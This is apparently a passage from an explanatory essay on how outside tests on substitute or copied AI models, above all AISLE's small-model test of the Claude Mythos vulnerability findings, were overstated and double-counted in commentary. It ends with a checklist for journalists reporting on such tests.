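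The entry is labelled as a case study from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Officials can come across a claim in such a catalogue long after the people who knew its limits have moved on. This entry made GPT-2 look somewhat easier to copy than it was, and made the copy look somewhat closer to the original than anyone had shown.

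### DALL-E mini and its name

While people waited for access to DALL-E 2 in the spring of 2022, anyone could use DALL-E mini for free. Its odd pictures spread widely that June, and a Twitter account called Weird Dall-E Mini Generations collected some of the strangest.

The volunteers who built DALL-E mini wrote in its documentation that DALL-E's pictures were much better, but people who shared DALL-E mini's pictures passed on its name without that documentation. OpenAI asked for a different name, and in June 2022 the volunteers renamed the model Craiyon.

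Anyone who mistook DALL-E mini's smeared faces for OpenAI's work would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could do, because DALL-E mini was an imitation of the DALL-E of January 2021, and OpenAI had since announced a stronger successor. A new name helps people who visit the site later, but it doesn't change the screenshots already in circulation. Nobody seems to have measured how many people were confused.

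### One test of the Mythos flaws, counted three times

The first exaggerated claims about Mythos were alarmist. In the New York Times, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area". He warned that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system. Many readers saw AISLE's result as an answer to claims like these.

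Fort opened his account of the test by saying that AISLE had isolated the relevant code before small models "recovered much of the same analysis". This is fair, but he didn't mention the hints until a list of limitations near the end. He also wrote that AISLE had taken "the specific vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's announcement, which could suggest all of them, although AISLE had tested two.

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could. He included the main caveat, that this was "in a simplified preparation". He added that Mythos was more sophisticated, though perhaps not by as much as Anthropic had implied.

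Those four words were missing from the next retelling, *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, in which the computer scientist and author Cal Newport drew on Marcus's article. Newport wrote that the chief executive of Hugging Face had reported running "all of the specific vulnerabilities" through small models. He then described an experiment by Fort as one of "several more similar findings", but it was the same experiment, which the Hugging Face executive had only been quoting. Newport's third source was the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose writing about Mythos also relied on AISLE.

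Counting one test three times can greatly change a reader's estimate. Suppose AISLE's result should halve the odds that Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws. A reader who starts at 50% should then move to 33%. If the same reader mistakes it for three independent results, they will halve the odds three times and end up at 11%.

A reader pointed out the double counting in a comment on the article, and complained that AISLE had given its models hints and very little code. Newport did not change the article. He had also judged Mythos's score of 83.1% on a security benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, to be solid incremental progress. Nobody disputed those scores, but a headline could also have reported that Mythos failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

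Schneier narrowed his description of AISLE's result within four days. He wrote on 13 April, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, that AISLE had managed to "replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found", but immediately added that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack. On 17 April, he and David Lie limited the claim to "many of Anthropic’s published anecdotes" in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026).

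Guardian readers got the broadest version in May, when Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that AISLE had "reproduced Anthropic’s published results", without qualification. Those results included working attacks on FreeBSD and Firefox, but AISLE hadn't built any attacks. Semgrep had published its counter-test almost four weeks before Schneier's article.

Other organisations then repeated the claim. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarised the Guardian essay and wrote that Mythos "doesn't evidently outperform other LLMs in finding software bugs". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described AISLE's result in almost the same words as Schneier and Lie. Neither passage mentions that AISLE had picked out the faulty code. Both passages largely repeated earlier commentary, but a reader could easily take them for further support from two respected institutions.

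The people who repeated the claim had ties to AISLE that most readers wouldn't have known about. Schneier reportedly advises the company, which none of the three pieces mentions. When AISLE launched, it announced that its investors included Hugging Face's chief scientist, Thomas Wolf (AISLE (2025) also named Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean). These ties don't make the result wrong, and Schneier's view was more balanced than the short quotations suggest. He wrote in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) that even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, models from five years ago could not.

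AISLE's evidence may have counted against Mythos in a second way. Schneier and Lie cited independent researchers who had found that AI that catches nearly every real bug also reports nonexistent flaws in repaired code. This finding closely matches the update AISLE had published on 9 April. If Schneier and Lie meant AISLE, they were using the failures of small models, which couldn't run code, as a reason to worry about Mythos, which could. It was still reasonable to ask Anthropic for the false-alarm rate.

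Some corrections also went too far. Semgrep wrote that AISLE had given its models a precise description of how the flaws worked. That overstates the help the models got, especially for FreeBSD, where they still had to find the overflow themselves. Someone who read only Semgrep could have concluded that AISLE's test showed nothing.

The retellings made finding such flaws look more common than the evidence showed, and made Anthropic's warning look more like an invention. The correction spread less widely than the claim, at least in these articles. AISLE had published caveats from the start, and critics had added more within ten days, yet the version in The Guardian a month later was among those with the fewest caveats. Nobody has compared how many people read each version.

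Officials seem to have relied on AISLE's test much less, if at all. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and published its own results, so it didn't need a substitute.

The GPT-2 story also shaped how people received the new claim. In a comment under Schneier and Lie's essay, a reader called the warning about Mythos "pure marketing hype" and likened it to OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, although the two models are very different.

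### What surveys can show

Surveys measure what people think of AI better than where they got their views. The Pew Research Center published two large US surveys on AI in 2025. In the first, a third of adults had used a chatbot, compared with nearly all of the AI experts Pew also surveyed. Among users, 61% of the experts but only 33% of the public had found chatbots very or extremely helpful. In the second, 53% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something, so many people evidently think AI is already good enough to fool them.

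Experts may think more highly of AI than the public does because they have better tools or use them more skilfully. The gap fits the reverse explanation equally well, since people who are impressed by AI are more likely to work on it and to pay for the best models. Knowledge may matter separately from use. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, although they tended to think it less capable. These findings are all correlational, and none shows that using a particular model changed anyone's mind.

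No survey seems to have measured exposure to copies. Asking people which model they had used wouldn't work, because someone who thought DALL-E mini belonged to OpenAI would report having used the original. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly giving people either GPT-2 or a copy under the same name.

### Why outsiders should keep testing copies

A public copy or another public model is often the only outside check on a developer's claim. In April 2026, most people who wanted to judge Mythos had only what Anthropic chose to publish, which Schneier and Lie called "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. Outsiders couldn't learn from that figure how many false alarms the model had raised before anyone selected reports for review.

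AISLE's test did expose an overstatement. Readers of the announcement could have thought that only a restricted model was able to spot such flaws, but the test showed that cheap models could spot at least one of them when shown the relevant code. Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos, later reported that other leading models run in the same scaffold "found a fair number of the same underlying bugs". But those models tended to stop after describing a flaw, while Mythos went on to combine small flaws into a working attack.

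Anyone can also repeat a test on a public model, as Chase Brower did when he exposed the false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD code. Most outsiders could not run the same check on Mythos.

Neither kind of test can show why a developer withheld its model. The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. That could be true even if the model was dangerous, and a substitute's score has no bearing on whether it is true.

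Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until they are independently verified. That is too strict, because a developer's detailed results are still evidence, and he applied a much looser standard to AISLE, which also had something to sell. Schneier and Lie made a better proposal: independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers. One of their readers objected that a dangerous model becomes harder to control once professors share it with their students. Audits and published figures avoid most of that problem, and would reduce the need to test developers' claims on substitutes.

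### A checklist for reporting on a substitute

Reporters can prevent most of these errors by answering seven questions. The table applies them to *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, The Decoder's article on the tests by AISLE and Vidoc Security. Its full headline adds that small open models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs" Anthropic had showcased.

| Question | Headline | Article |
|---|---|---|
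| What kind of substitute did the testers use? | Small open models | Names the models, including Vidoc's two large closed ones |
| What was the task, and did the models get hints? | "Hunt" suggests a search | Mentions code snippets, but no hints |
| How many runs were there, and how many failed? | Nothing | Gives failures on OpenBSD and some numbers of runs |
| How many false alarms did the models raise? | Nothing | Describes the errors on repaired FreeBSD code |
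| How much effort and money did the testers spend? | Nothing | Gives some prices, but no comparison with Mythos |
| What do the testers stand to gain? | Nothing | Calls both tests independent and doesn't mention that both firms sell rival tools |
| What did nobody test? | Nothing | Notes that Mythos may still be better at attacks, but not that nobody searched a whole program |

The Decoder's article was much more accurate than its headline. It explained near the top that neither firm disputed Mythos's overall performance, which is hard to reconcile with a myth that "crumbles". The article did make one error, saying that the small models found other "workable paths" to an attack on FreeBSD. Fort had called them plausible starting points and hadn't tried them.

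A headline can't fit all seven answers, but it can include the one that changes the meaning most. Here, that is the task the models were given. An accurate headline would have been no longer than the original: "Shown the faulty code, small AI models spot one Mythos bug but mostly miss another".
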